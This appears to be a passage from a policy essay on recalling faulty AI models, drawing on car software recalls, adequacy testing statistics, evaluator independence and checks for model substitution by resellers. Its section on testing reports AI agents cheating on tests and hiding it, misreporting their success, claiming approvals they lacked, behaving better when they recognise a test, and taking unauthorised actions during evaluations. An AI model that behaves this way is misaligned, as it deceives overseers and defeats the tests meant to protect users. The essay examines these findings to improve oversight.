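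The pass mark also has to account for repeated attempts. Suppose a patch that only just reaches the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A developer that tries ten such patches has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Each new attempt should be tested on new questions, and the developer should report the attempts that failed.

Someone other than the developer should write the test questions and keep them secret. Otherwise the developer may train on them, perhaps without meaning to. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game the benchmarks.

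The questions should also go well beyond the original complaint. For the painkiller error, they should cover other medicines, other languages, long conversations and the prompts that business customers use. Some should resemble the data that caused the fault, because Dubiński and colleagues found that faults can reappear on such questions. The tester can write these only if the developer discloses what it knows about the cause.

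The original and patched versions should then answer the same questions. Comparing their results shows how much the patch changed and protects the developer from blame for wrong answers to questions that are hard for both versions. The tester should report the results for each type of question as well as the total, because an improvement on a common type can hide a decline on a rare one.

The tester should also check for regressions by counting how often the patched model refuses reasonable questions and repeating the tests for faults that the developer has already repaired. General tests of ability aren't enough. Dubiński and colleagues trained one GPT-4o model on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes containing poison. It did as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness, but gave harmful answers to 8.7% of requests for something to do on a fishing trip. According to Goodfire's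 *On Optimism for Interpretability*, OpenAI's own testing didn't prevent the excessive flattery in GPT-4o, which became apparent only when users reported it.

The last part of the test is monitoring the model in use, where people ask questions that no tester thought of. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In around 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in another 2% or so it seriously evaded oversight, for example by claiming an approval that it didn't have. A developer could search its own traffic for a declared fault in the same way. With 400,000 questions a day about children's doses, it would have 300,000 to check within 18 hours. But monitoring can't replace the earlier tests, because if the patch has failed, parents will already have received about 15 answers recommending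 a triple dose among those 300,000.

### How many trials are enough

If a model fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough trials to push that chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. The number of trials needed is therefore about 3 ÷ *p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a limit of one in 100,000, the test needs 299,572 trials without a failure, close to the rule's estimate of 300,000.

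This test can easily reject a good patch. A model that fails once in 200,000 answers has half the allowed failure rate, but only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a failure. A longer test that allows a few failures gives the same protection against bad patches and passes more good ones.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 200,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in a million |
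|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 475,000 | 1 | 31% | 92% |
| 630,000 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 2,000,000 | 12 | 79% | Over 99% |

Even the longest of these tests is affordable for short answers. At one cent per answer, 2 million would cost $20,000. Testing agents costs more because a single run can take hours. At $10 a run, 300,000 runs would cost $3 million, so a regulator would probably have to accept a weaker limit before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

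Somebody also has to mark the answers. People can't read 300,000 of them in a reasonable time, so another AI model would mark most of them, and it would make mistakes. If it detects only 80% of the triple doses, 300,000 apparently clean answers show only that the true rate is below one in 80,000. NIST, the US standards institute, used an automated tool to look for agents that had cheated in tests. People confirmed each case of successful cheating the tool reported, but NIST warned that it could still have missed some. The tester can measure how often the marking model misses wrong answers by including some that are already known to be wrong.

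When testing an agent, the grader has to check how it passed as well as whether it did. In Kouremetis's study, when the models were not told to avoid cheating, they passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% honestly.

The trials must also be independent. Asking one question 300,000 times shows very little about how the model handles any other question. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan of how often agents cheat, with 25 scenarios and five repeats of each variant. Suppose a model went through each scenario five times and never cheated. If all 125 runs were independent, the tester could be 95% confident that the model cheats less than 2.4% of the time. But a model may cheat every time in some scenarios and never in others. Then the repeats add almost no information, and the tester can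 only rule out a rate above about 11%. That is enough to distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8% of runs, from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8%, but not to show that a patch removed a rare fault.

### When the test doesn't resemble real use

The rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate applies to real use only if the test questions are a fair sample of what people ask.

Suppose the painkiller error happens only when a parent mentions both strengths of the medicine in one hurried message. Such messages make up 1% of real questions about doses, and the model gets one in 200 of them wrong, which gives the overall rate of one in 20,000. Now suppose the patch does nothing and the tester asks 300,000 questions.

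| Share of hurried messages in the test | Number of them | Expected failures | Chance that the useless patch passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as in real use | 3,000 | 15 | About one in 3 million |
| 0.1% | 300 | 1.5 | 22% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A tester who writes only tidy questions would be certain to pass a patch that had changed nothing, no matter how many questions they asked. Testing the old version first should reveal the problem, because that version would make far fewer than the expected 15 errors. Ideally, the tester would use questions from real conversations, with anything that identifies the user removed. They could also add extra hurried messages and weight the results to match real use. This takes fewer trials, but the tester has to know which messages are dangerous.

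Some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it, as a human driver might with an examiner in the car, which can make the result misleadingly good. Anthropic changed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to register that it was being tested, and in some of these experiments the model misbehaved more often. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discusses this work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) as a case where a simple method did better than more complicated ones.

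As a different precaution, the researchers who trained Claude not to blackmail used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the test scenarios, so the scenarios couldn't have been in that training data. This precaution becomes harder to take with each new model, because published tests end up in the training data.

Testers have often looked for signs of recognition in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Asking the model isn't reliable either. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. All five cheated and most wouldn't admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

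A model's ability to recognize a test probably matters little for the painkiller error, because an ordinary question about a dose looks the same whether a parent or a tester sends it. It matters much more when agents are tested in elaborate fictional scenarios. A regulator should give less weight to a clean result in those scenarios and more to monitoring.

### Who could run the tests

The developer is technically best placed to test a patch because it holds the old version, the logs and the computing power, and it may be better than outsiders at finding faults. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an automated system that finds as many ways past the company's filters as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. The company compared the two on its biological weapons filters between April and September 2026 and declared the goal complete in October.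 But Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result. A developer that tests its own patch is also judging its own work, and has a strong reason to find that the patch worked.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that already tests frontier models, and it doesn't depend on developers for income. It could run an adequacy test if it had access to the model before and after the patch. But testing dangerous agents carries risks. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents powered by the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a UK evaluation. NHTSA can test a faulty car on a closed track, but an agent with internet access may act outside its test environment.

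Private testers can also evaluate models at scale. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company writes its own test items and keeps them private so they stay out of training data. It also collects new attacks through public competitions. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. These methods would suit an adequacy test, but the tracker itself measures broad hazards when a model is released, while an adequacy test needs new questions about one declared fault.

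Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

Evaluators' funding is part of the problem. Transluce, the non-profit that studied the coding sessions, discloses its funding in unusual detail. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It took no money directly from the companies and had carried out no paid evaluations. The policy follows the AEF-1 standard, which requires evaluators to publish rules on conflicts of interest.

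Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious gaps. It doesn't cover evaluators who recently worked for the developer or have a job offer pending. It also can't address evaluators' fear that they won't get to test the next model if they write a harsh report. Disclosure does little to reduce that fear, but a regulator could remove much of it by choosing the evaluator, charging the developer for the work and requiring it to provide access.

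Cotra has a more basic objection. She thinks outside verification is valuable but much of the discussion is premature, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She is right about that risk, and no adequacy test could certify that a model will never blackmail anyone. But a recall would normally concern a particular fault, and many faults are much easier to define. For example, a pharmacist can say whether a dose is three times too high. For faults like that, the developer could run the trials on its own computers, using questions that an outside tester had written and withheld until the day of the trials. The tester could then mark a random sample of the answers.

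## Confirming that the fix reached every copy

A remedy that passes every test can still leave people at risk if some cars never receive it. NHTSA tracks the share of recalled cars that get the fix, called the completion rate, which is close to 100% for Tesla's software recalls. AI developers publish no equivalent figure, and it is often unclear what they should count for a model.

### What the quarterly reports prove

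The completion rates in makers' quarterly reports depend heavily on the type of repair, as two Tesla recalls show. The Autopilot recall, 23V-838, needed only an over-the-air update. Recall 24V-967 covered 487 cars whose airbags could tear as they inflated, a defect that a software update can't fix (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967*, 2026).

| Quarterly report | Autopilot software | Torn airbags |
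|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 94.4% | 45.4% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 56.9% |
| 4 | 98.1% | 65.7% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 69.8% |
| 6 | 98.6% | 74.9% |
| 7 | 98.7% | – |
| 8 | 98.8% | – |

The number of cars Tesla had fixed rose from 1,821,966 to 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 (99%) in the Autopilot recall, and from 122 to 365 of 487 (75%) in the airbag recall. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the software update, because Tesla began sending out the Autopilot fix about two months before it wrote to owners. But the gap was still 24 percentage points after six quarters.

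Two other Tesla recalls followed the same pattern. A software repair for cars that might not detect an unlatched hood reached 99.3% of them after eight quarters (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554*, 2026). A recall of trim panels that could fall off had reached only 46% of the affected cars after three quarters (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 25V170*, 2026).

The last cars take a long time to repair, even with wireless updates. Tesla repaired 1,858 cars in the final quarter covered by the Autopilot reports and had 23,728 left. At that pace it would need more than three years to finish, and the pace was falling.

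Some of those cars have probably left the road. In all eight reports, Tesla listed no car as unreachable and none as removed (scrapped, stolen or exported), which is implausible for two million cars over two years. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V239* (2026) shows that Ford listed 175 vehicles as unreachable and two as removed in a recall of only 24,655. The completion rate among Teslas still in use may therefore be a little higher than 98.8%.

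NHTSA's definition of "remedied" also includes products that the maker inspected and found not to need the remedy, and products returned to inventory. The published total doesn't separate these from actual repairs.

A high completion rate does not show whether the remedy works. NHTSA was still investigating the Autopilot remedy after Tesla had installed it in nearly all the recalled cars.

### The rear-camera recall

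The highest figure is for Tesla's rear-camera recall, 26V-283. Tesla reported more than 99.92% in its first filing, on 4 May 2026, 23 days after it began sending out the fix.

The way the fault spread helps explain this. The recall covered only cars that had run version 2026.8.6, so all of them had recently been online and installed an update. A car that had sat for months in a garage without a signal would have received neither the faulty version nor the fix. The Autopilot recall, by contrast, covered every car with Autopilot, including those whose owners seldom update them.

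The 99.92% figure is Tesla's own count. NHTSA's *Rearview Camera Image May Not Display/FMVSS 111* (2026) sets out when the formal reports are due. If Tesla wrote to owners on 3 July as planned, its first quarterly report was due by 30 October 2026 and its last annual report is due in 2031. By then Tesla will have little left to report, unless a later update brings the fault back.

### Ford's repairs that didn't happen

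A Tesla sends its software version to the company. When a dealer installs software, the carmaker may have only a record that the service tool ran and a technician closed the job. Ford found that many of its records were wrong.

In October 2018, Ford recalled 1,282,596 Focus cars because a valve in the fuel system could stick open and make the engine stall. The engine software didn't adequately detect the problem, so the remedy included new software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V369* (2026), Ford has now recalled 257,868 of these cars again because they may not have the correct software, even though it had recorded them as repaired. Some owners could have driven for more than seven years believing that Ford had fixed their cars.

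Ford discovered the problem in November 2024, when its quality staff asked for an audit of the software on a sample of repaired vehicles. Ford first reviewed three recalls but found too little data to confirm the repairs. It told NHTSA in December and began checking the software of every vehicle repaired under several recalls. Ford's *Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination* gives the results for two of these recalls. In one, 94.1% of the repairs had the correct software, but in the other only 86.1% did. For a third recall, Ford found that the figure was 98.8%.

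These errors can make a mediocre completion rate look good. If a maker reports 90% completion but only 86.1% of those repairs are real, the true rate is about 77%.

Older repairs were harder to check because Ford had since changed its service tool and much of the historical data was missing. The second Focus recall therefore includes cars that Ford knows have the wrong software and others whose software it can't confirm. Ford doesn't say how many are in each group. Ford also had to enlarge the recall in July 2026 because a filter in its filing system had left out cars in some US territories.

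The Focus was one of many models in that round of repeat recalls, which covered more than 387,000 vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right, Has To Re-Recall Over 387,000 Vehicles* (2026). They include 44,963 F-150 pickups from 2014 that could suddenly downshift into first gear, according to Pickup Truck Talk's *2014 Ford F-150 Recall*. Another 10,742 F-150s could briefly engage reverse as the driver shifted out of park, according to NHTSA. In a separate case, Ford's diesel trucks could be left with an older software version that lacked the remedy because the installation steps ran in the wrong order, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Ford recalls diesel trucks for fuel pump issue*.

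Ford knew of no accidents or injuries related to the Focus fault. The false records could still have misled NHTSA, which opened a recall query into the 2018 recall after receiving 98 incident reports. If a car recorded as repaired stalls, the remedy may be inadequate, or the car may never have received it. Investigators can't tell which from a record that only shows the job was closed.

For the new Focus recall, technicians must validate the software part numbers before they can close the job. Over-the-air updates make such checks easier, because the car can report its version after every installation. But the maker still has to declare the update and keep the records. NHTSA didn't know which cars had Tesla's visibility update, although Tesla had sent it wirelessly.

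### A number for the approved software

UN Regulation 156, which applies in the European Union, Japan and some other markets, lets inspectors check the software in a car. It provides for a software identification number, or RXSWIN, for each system that needs approval. The X stands for the number of the regulation that governs the system, so steering software under Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN.

The carmaker assigns the software identification number and keeps a register of the software versions it covers, along with data for checking that nobody has altered the code. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and compare it with the approval. The maker must change the number when an update requires a new or extended approval. If the car doesn't store these numbers, the maker must give the authority a list of the approved software versions instead.

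This would have exposed some failures like Ford's, since anyone with a reader could have found the old number in a supposedly repaired car. But a small repair may not affect the approval, in which case the number stays the same and the inspector also needs the exact software version.

A hosted model would need a number for its whole configuration, including the weights, system prompt, filters and routing rules. Some services already return a simple version of this number, called a system fingerprint, with their answers. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) collected fingerprints during repeated 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o. OpenAI's service returned a single fingerprint, while a company reselling access returned four different ones. That could mean the reseller was switching between models. But a fingerprint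 is text that passes through the reseller, so a dishonest reseller could fake it. A developer could prevent this by cryptographically signing the number together with each answer, as carmakers sign their updates.

### Why "updated everywhere" may be untrue

When a developer announces a fix, it has often changed only which model one name refers to. A fix to the model behind a general name, such as gpt-4o, doesn't reach business customers who request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Many of them choose snapshots so that an update can't break their products.

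Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell other developers' models from their own data centres. They may install a new version later than the developer does and can add their own filters.

Some customers have fine-tuned a model, which means training it further on their own data. Replacing the original doesn't repair the customer's version, because its weights are different. Someone has to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired model and test the result for side effects. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on computer code also changed how it continued Wikipedia articles.

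Suppose the developer in the painkiller example retrains its model and points the general name to the new weights. The 400,000 daily questions about children's doses might then divide as follows, using invented figures.

| Where the question goes | Questions a day | Does the patch reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | 240,000 | Yes |
| Business products using the general name | 60,000 | Yes |
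| Business products using the old snapshot | 50,000 | Only when the customer switches |
| Cloud resellers | 40,000 | Only when the reseller installs it |
| Fine-tuned versions | 10,000 | Only after new training |

The patch reaches 75% of the questions on the first day. The other 100,000 questions still produce about five triple doses a day. A completion rate for a hosted model should therefore measure the share of relevant requests that the repaired version answers. Counting the servers or customers that have the patch would be much less informative, because one popular parenting app may get more questions about doses than a thousand small businesses.

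The developer can count most of these requests in its own logs, but it needs figures from the cloud companies and can't get them from resellers it doesn't know about. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers, so the services' customers include people who care which model they are using.

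### Detecting the wrong model from its answers

Outsiders can check some of this without anyone's cooperation, because two versions of a model tend to write slightly differently. Gao and colleagues compare answers from a service with answers from a reference copy that the tester trusts. They send both the same prompts several times and measure how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two texts match. They then calculate a distance between the two sets:

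distance = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers should match across the sets about as often as they match within them, so the distance should be close to zero. The tester can check whether a larger distance could be due to chance by shuffling the answers between the sets many times and recalculating the distance each time.

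In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change to the model, such as compressing its weights to save money or adding a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested. All of Together AI's services passed, as did all those of some other companies.

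A different result doesn't prove that a company swapped the model, because compressing the weights or setting up the software incorrectly can also change the output. But some services' outputs differed from those of Meta's weights as much as a different model's would.

More recent studies found larger discrepancies among resellers. Lin and colleagues trained software to recognise 24 models from their answers to 55 questions, then tested ten commercial resellers. The software identified 97% of answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5, compared with between 13% and 97% of answers from each reseller. Some resellers might have served GPT-5 with altered prompts or settings, but that seems unlikely to explain a share as low as 13%.

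Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models offered by three of the unofficial services, and 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google, but only about 37% through the unofficial services. The researchers caution that a failed check suggests, but does not prove, that a service substituted another model. Wrong answers could harm a patient whether or not the model was swapped. If Google corrected a medical error in the model, its tests would not cover the answers these customers receive.

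Old versions of a model are the hardest to detect, and a service might also send only some of its requests to another model. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) look for individual answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. They run each answer through their own copy of the model and measure how surprising its words are compared with the model's normal output. Honest services use different settings, which can make all their answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose surprise is still more than three standard deviations above the model's normal level.

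The method wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. The table shows how often it detected a service that claimed to offer the model Qwen3.8-27B but sent one in ten requests to something else. Each audit used 200 requests.

| Model that answered the other requests | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | 100% | 100% |
| A smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
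| The previous version, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| The previous version, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The weak results matter most for a recall, because a copy that missed the patch is a previous version. A patched model may also differ from the old one much less than two separate releases do. In the setting with short answers, Mei and colleagues found that neither Gao's method nor the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ever detected the previous version when it handled one request in ten. They had adapted both methods for the comparison, so the originals might do better under other conditions. A host that never installed the patch would also use the old version for every request, which should usually be easier to detect.

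*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sensitive method, which uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words. The method sends a service the single letter "x" every hour and records the probabilities for the first piece of the reply. These vary slightly between requests, so it compares averages over many requests. In experiments, it could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, against $146 for Gao's method.

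Researchers followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that nobody had announced. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models running on companies' servers. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. They found no suspected changes in the 19 OpenAI services, which suggests that fixed versions can remain unchanged.

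A regulator could use this method to see whether a reseller's service changed when the reseller claimed to have installed a patch, and whether it changed again afterwards. However, only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on one large marketplace revealed the probabilities. The method also can't show what changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) points out that new hardware or a routing error can alter the output too. A dishonest company could also learn to recognise the monitoring requests and answer them with the expected model.

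None of these tests would reliably confirm that a service has a filter that blocks only triple doses, because such a filter would leave nearly every other answer unchanged. The tester would have to ask about painkillers, and would need about 60,000 answers without a failure to be 95% confident that the service makes the error less than once in 20,000 answers. At one cent per question, that would cost $600 for each service, while one of Mei's audits costs less than 16 cents in usage charges. Identity tests are useful because they are cheap enough to run on every service. If a reseller's model matches the version that passed the adequacy test, the regulator has less need to repeat the whole test there.

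Mei's and Gao's methods also need a reference copy of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model would have to run the reference itself or give the regulator access. The best arrangement would probably combine signed version numbers from developers and cloud companies with surprise tests by outsiders. The signed numbers would cover every request, and the tests would make it riskier to lie about them.

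### Open-weight copies that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model can't force anyone to accept a fix, because a downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer. Fixing the original also doesn't fix derivatives, which others have made by fine-tuning the model, compressing it or combining it with another. Removing the faulty weights from a website stops new downloads from that site but doesn't affect existing copies.

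The nearest comparison in the car industry is a parts supplier, which sells a component without knowing who will drive the car. If the component is defective, the supplier has to tell NHTSA which carmakers bought it. Each carmaker then recalls its own cars and finds the owners through state records. This works because each company in the chain knows which company it sold to.

Even so, millions of American cars still had their original Takata airbag inflators more than a decade after the large recalls began. The inflators could explode and throw metal at the driver, and they have killed more than two dozen people in the United States. Carmakers wrote to owners repeatedly and sometimes sent people to their homes. The repair was free, but many owners had moved, bought the car second-hand or ignored the letters.

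An open-weight developer starts with much less information, but it usually knows who the biggest hosts are. Gao and colleagues found nine companies selling access to Llama models by looking at the market. A duty like the parts supplier's could require the developer to keep a list of commercial hosts and notify them of a safety defect. The developer's licence could require hosts above a certain size to register a contact. The hosts could then install the corrected version centrally, and outsiders could check them with the tests above. Chauvin's results suggest that hosts already change these models fairly often, so installing a repair shouldn't be an unusual burden.

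Notifying hosts would not help with private copies, but the developer can publish a warning for their users that names the affected versions, describes the harm and explains how to test for it. Websites that distribute models could show the warning on the pages of the original and its known derivatives, and email it to account holders who had downloaded any of these models. Derivatives often name the model they came from, though their makers can leave this out.

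The developer can also publish replacement weights. People will be more willing to switch if the new version is as capable as the old one and runs on the same hardware. Small patches that users can apply to fine-tuned versions would help too, although somebody would have to test each patch with each fine-tuned version.

How well a warning and a replacement model work depends on the fault. If a medical chatbot recommends triple doses, most people running it will want that corrected, so a clear warning and a good replacement could fix many of the copies that matter. If the model helps people make weapons, the most dangerous users will keep the old version, and a high completion rate among everyone else would be a poor measure of the remaining risk.

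The developer couldn't calculate a true completion rate in either case, because it wouldn't know how many copies exist. Download counts are a poor substitute, since one person may download a model ten times and another may copy a single download onto a thousand machines. The developer could instead report how many known hosts have switched to the fixed version, how much traffic those hosts handle, and how often people still download the old version and its derivatives. The regulator should treat all other copies as unrepaired.

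## Checking updates before they are released

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its developer has to find dangerous faults before publishing the weights. Carmakers and developers of hosted models can repair faults later, but a government can still require them to check an update before releasing it. The European Union and China require this for cars, although neither inspects every update. The United States leaves the check to the carmaker.

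### How UN Regulation 156 works

A carmaker can still change a car overnight with a software update after type approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) sets rules for those changes. The EU has phased it in since July 2022, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

The vehicle authority first checks the carmaker's procedures. Every carmaker needs a software update management system, which covers how it records software versions, identifies which cars an update suits, tests the update and delivers it securely. If the system is good enough, the authority issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. RDW's *Software updates* explains that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, keeps checking the carmaker during that time and can change or withdraw the certificate early. The carmaker also needs approval for the vehicle itself, for which RDW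 validates the carmaker's tests or runs its own.

For each update, the maker must then assess whether the change affects anything the authority approved. It checks whether the approval documents would need changing, whether the old test results still cover the car, and whether any changed function affects the approval. A new map display would normally pass all three checks, but an update that makes the car steer harder to stay in its lane probably would not.

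The maker keeps a record of the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the maker sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. This record might have helped with the release that made Waymo's cars pass school buses, because engineers would have had to list the features that relied on the new predictions. It would have prevented the fault only if someone had then tested those features near a school bus.

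If an update affects a car's type approval, the maker has to go to the authority before releasing it. The authority can decide that the existing approval still covers the car, ask for more tests, or extend the approval. If the maker concludes that the update doesn't affect the approval, it can release it without asking. For most updates, the system is therefore closer to self-certification than the name "type approval" suggests. It differs from self-certification mainly because the authority has examined the maker's procedures in advance and can inspect the records afterwards.

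The last set of rules covers installation. The maker must tell the owner what the update is for, what it changes and how long it will take. If installing it while driving could be dangerous, the maker must prevent anyone from driving the car until it finishes. If the update fails or stops halfway, the car has to return to its previous software, as the testing company UL explains, or at least reach a safe state. These rules wouldn't have helped with Tesla's blank rear cameras, because that faulty update installed correctly.

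### China's filing rules

China requires carmakers to file every over-the-air update with the government. In February 2025, the industry ministry and the market regulator, which handles recalls, issued a joint notice that sorts updates by what they change.

| Type of update | What the maker must do first |
|---|---|
| Leaves the main approved specifications unchanged | File the update |
| Changes those specifications | Get the product approval changed, then file |
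| Adds automated driving that doesn't need constant supervision | Get the ministry's approval |
| Removes a safety defect | File a recall plan with the market regulator as well |

A month later, three people died in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using driver assistance until seconds before it crashed. In April the ministry told carmakers to test driver assistance properly before release and to stop trying out unfinished versions on customers. In August the two agencies published a draft notice that would bar carmakers from releasing inadequately tested software or using updates to hide defects. GB 44496, a compulsory standard on software updates that closely resembles Regulation 156, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

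A ban on hiding defects is hard to enforce if the regulator doesn't know that an update exists. A filing gives officials a date and a stated purpose, which they can compare with complaints and crashes. NHTSA had to write to Tesla to get that information about the 2021 emergency-light update. But a filing doesn't prove that the stated purpose is true. A maker could describe a repair as an improvement as easily in China as anywhere else.

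The ban on public testing is harder to define. Tesla sold FSD as a "beta" in the United States for years, and every maker learns from cars on the road. A regulator could reasonably ask whether the maker set a required level of performance before release and whether the software reached it. If so, collecting data afterwards is ordinary monitoring, but a maker that relies on customers to find out whether its software is safe is testing on the public.

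### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in Europe

In the United States, Tesla sends cars new versions of FSD without prior approval, and NHTSA investigates afterwards. In the EU, Tesla first had to get approval from a national authority, and it applied to RDW.

The review took more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 1,000 test runs, with more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, some of it in extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million km driven with FSD in Europe to data from recent Teslas without FSD, and its own experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. According to RDW, Tesla was due to demonstrate compliance in February 2026, and the approval came on 10 April. It covered one software version, 2026.3.6, which had to meet more than 400 requirements (The Next Web, 2026).

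Because FSD didn't fit all the existing rules, the Dutch approval started an EU procedure for new technology, according to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency. The applicant has to show that the technology is at least as safe as the existing rules would make it. At first the approval applied only in the Netherlands, but other countries can choose to recognise it. Finland did so on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026). Member states may vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

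Under RDW's conditions for FSD, drivers may take their hands off the wheel but remain responsible and must be ready to take over at once. Sensors check whether they are watching the road, and a driver who keeps looking away temporarily loses the use of FSD. Tesla must report safety-critical incidents and send RDW performance reports, originally at least once a year (Electrek, 2026) and now monthly. RDW can impose measures on Tesla if the performance reports reveal a problem.

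In June, RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This is encouraging, but by the rule of three it is still consistent with a rate of one relevant incident every 8 million km. The distance is also too short to show much about deaths. The Netherlands has roughly one road death for every 200 million km driven, so even a system five times as deadly as average would more likely than not have killed nobody over 24 million km. RDW doesn't explain what counts as relevant, or whether FSD was on for the whole distance. In late November RDW said it still hadn't needed to intervene, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

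Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given RDW safety figures that independent researchers considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW replied that it had checked Tesla's data and done extensive testing of its own. That is a good answer if the tests were sound, but outsiders can't judge whether they were, because RDW treats part of the evidence as commercially sensitive.

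Schröder (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD in Europa* on internal emails that show Tesla pressuring RDW during the review. A company has an obvious motive to do this when it needs official approval to sell a product. The pressure works differently after a sale, because the agency then has to act and the company can delay.

In November RDW approved a later FSD update that Tesla had requested, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The original version let drivers set FSD to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, which allowed 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. The update lowers the maximum to 10%, which allows 55 km/h in the same zone, and returns the setting to zero each time the car starts. It also renames the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

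RDW assessed the changes and found that they wouldn't harm the system's performance or have unexpected effects. It concluded that the April approval still applied without amendment and informed nine other countries that had recognised it, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). San Vicente (2026), in *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*, dates a sign-off to 16 November and says drivers must keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

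An authority can therefore review an update without repeating the whole approval. But after 18 months of testing, RDW still approved a setting that let cars drive at 50% above the speed limit. Germany said it would support EU approval only if Tesla reduced this to 10% and renamed the system, and France and Sweden raised similar concerns about speeding. More test runs wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, because RDW also had to decide how much speeding a driver-assistance system should permit.

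### The Cybercab's certification

The United States has no equivalent review, even for a car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of such cars, called Cybercabs. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable federal standards.

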